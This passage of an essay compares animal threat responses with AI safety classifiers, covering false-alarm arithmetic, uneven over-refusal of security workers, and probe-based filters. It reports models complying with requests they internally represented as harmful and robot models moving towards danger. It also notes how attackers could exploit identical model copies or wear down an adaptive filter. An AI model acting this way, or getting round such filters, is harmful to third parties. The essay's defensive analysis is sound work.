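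Speed can also help the defence. Developers can retrain a filter and protect every user within days, whereas a useful mutation takes many generations to spread through a population of crabs. But each retraining can make the filter more cautious. An Anthropic spokesperson warned of "more false positives as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

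Uniformity is a more lasting weakness. Members of most species differ in how cautious they are (only nine of the 24 rats switched levers), so a trick that works on one animal may fail on the next. Copies of the same model behind the same filter have nearly identical weaknesses, and an attacker who finds one can use it against every copy until the developer notices.

### One million requests

Suppose that a filter screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore catches 90 attacks and misses 10, but it also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Reducing the rate of false alarms improves this quickly:

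| Harmless requests flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In the first row, the filter raises about 111 false alarms for every attack it stops. This is close to the 99 needless flights per real danger that the smoke detector principle allows an animal when an attack is 100 times as harmful as fleeing. By the same reasoning, the filter is worth having if the average attack it stops would do more harm than 111 wrongly blocked requests. That is easily true of a cyberattack on a hospital but not of a rude joke.

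The comparison fails on who is harmed by mistakes. A mouse misses meals when it reacts to false alarms and may die when it misses a real threat, and natural selection weighs both mistakes by their effect on the number of its descendants. A filter's false alarms harm users, while the attacks it misses usually harm third parties. The developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one missed attack, but gets more evidence about the false alarms. Users complain immediately when their requests are blocked, while the future victims of a missed attack do not know that the filter exists.

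False alarms are also spread unevenly. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from people who work in computer security, and 8,000 of the false alarms are among those requests. The filter then blocks 80% of their requests but only about 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1%, but the model is close to useless for security workers, who are the people most able to repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

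A mouse can correct some of its false alarms, because its response to a harmless disc fades with repetition. Hawks do not deliberately wear down this response, so mice face little danger of exploitation. A filter that adapted in the same way would be easy to exploit, since an attacker could send harmless requests until it stopped reacting.

Developers can instead make each false alarm less disruptive. According to an Anthropic help page, the safeguards on its Fable models redirect some requests rather than block them. If a redirected request inconveniences a user one-fifth as much as a blocked one, the filter in the first row is worthwhile whenever an attack does more harm than about 22 blocked requests, instead of 111. Risk assessment helps mice in a similar way, since they lose less by pausing to investigate than by running away.

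In practice, a filter's false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than the number of attacks it misses, because missed attacks don't appear in records of refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how often each version of its filter refused requests in its first week of public use. When only one request in 10,000 is harmful, nearly all refusals are false alarms. In the example, the filter refuses 1.009% of all requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

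### From recognising harm to avoiding it

In a fruit fly, the neurons that detect looming objects connect directly to the neuron that makes it jump. A language model isn't guaranteed to have a similar connection between detecting harm and avoiding it. Models have complied with requests even when their activations represented the requests as harmful, and the robot models that Vo and Phung tested mostly moved towards the danger.

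Animals also do not always act on a threat they have detected, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Pygmy bluetongue lizards kept basking after recognising the scent of a snake, and a mouse can detect a looming disc without fleeing.

The connection between recognising harm and avoiding it seems looser still when the harm is to someone else. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex in 11 rats and gave 12 others saline. Unlike the saline rats, the drugged rats did not move away from the lever that shocked their neighbour, but they froze about as much when the neighbour received a shock. They appear to have recognised the harm without avoiding it. However, Keysers and Gazzola report that silencing this region also reduces the fear that rats catch from one another, so the drug may have weakened recognition as well.

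Avoidance may also fail because of habit, judging by the rats that had practised for longer. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues suggest that habits are less sensitive to their social consequences. An AI agent that has practised one kind of task heavily might have a similar problem, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that it does.

Developers can directly build a connection between detecting harm and avoiding it, which evolution took a long time to produce in animals. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe on the model's activations as its first stage. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe's result with that of a separate classifier and can block the exchange. The model's representation of harm can then stop an answer that the model would otherwise have given. Of the four systems the paper compares, this one was the hardest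 to defeat and the most efficient to run.

The connection is only as reliable as the probe, which may respond to wording or miss a new kind of harm. It also provides fewer responses than an animal has, since even a mouse can run or freeze. Blocking an answer is usually safe in a conversation, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more damage than one that finishes. An agent would therefore need to judge whether to stop, undo what it has done or ask a person for help.
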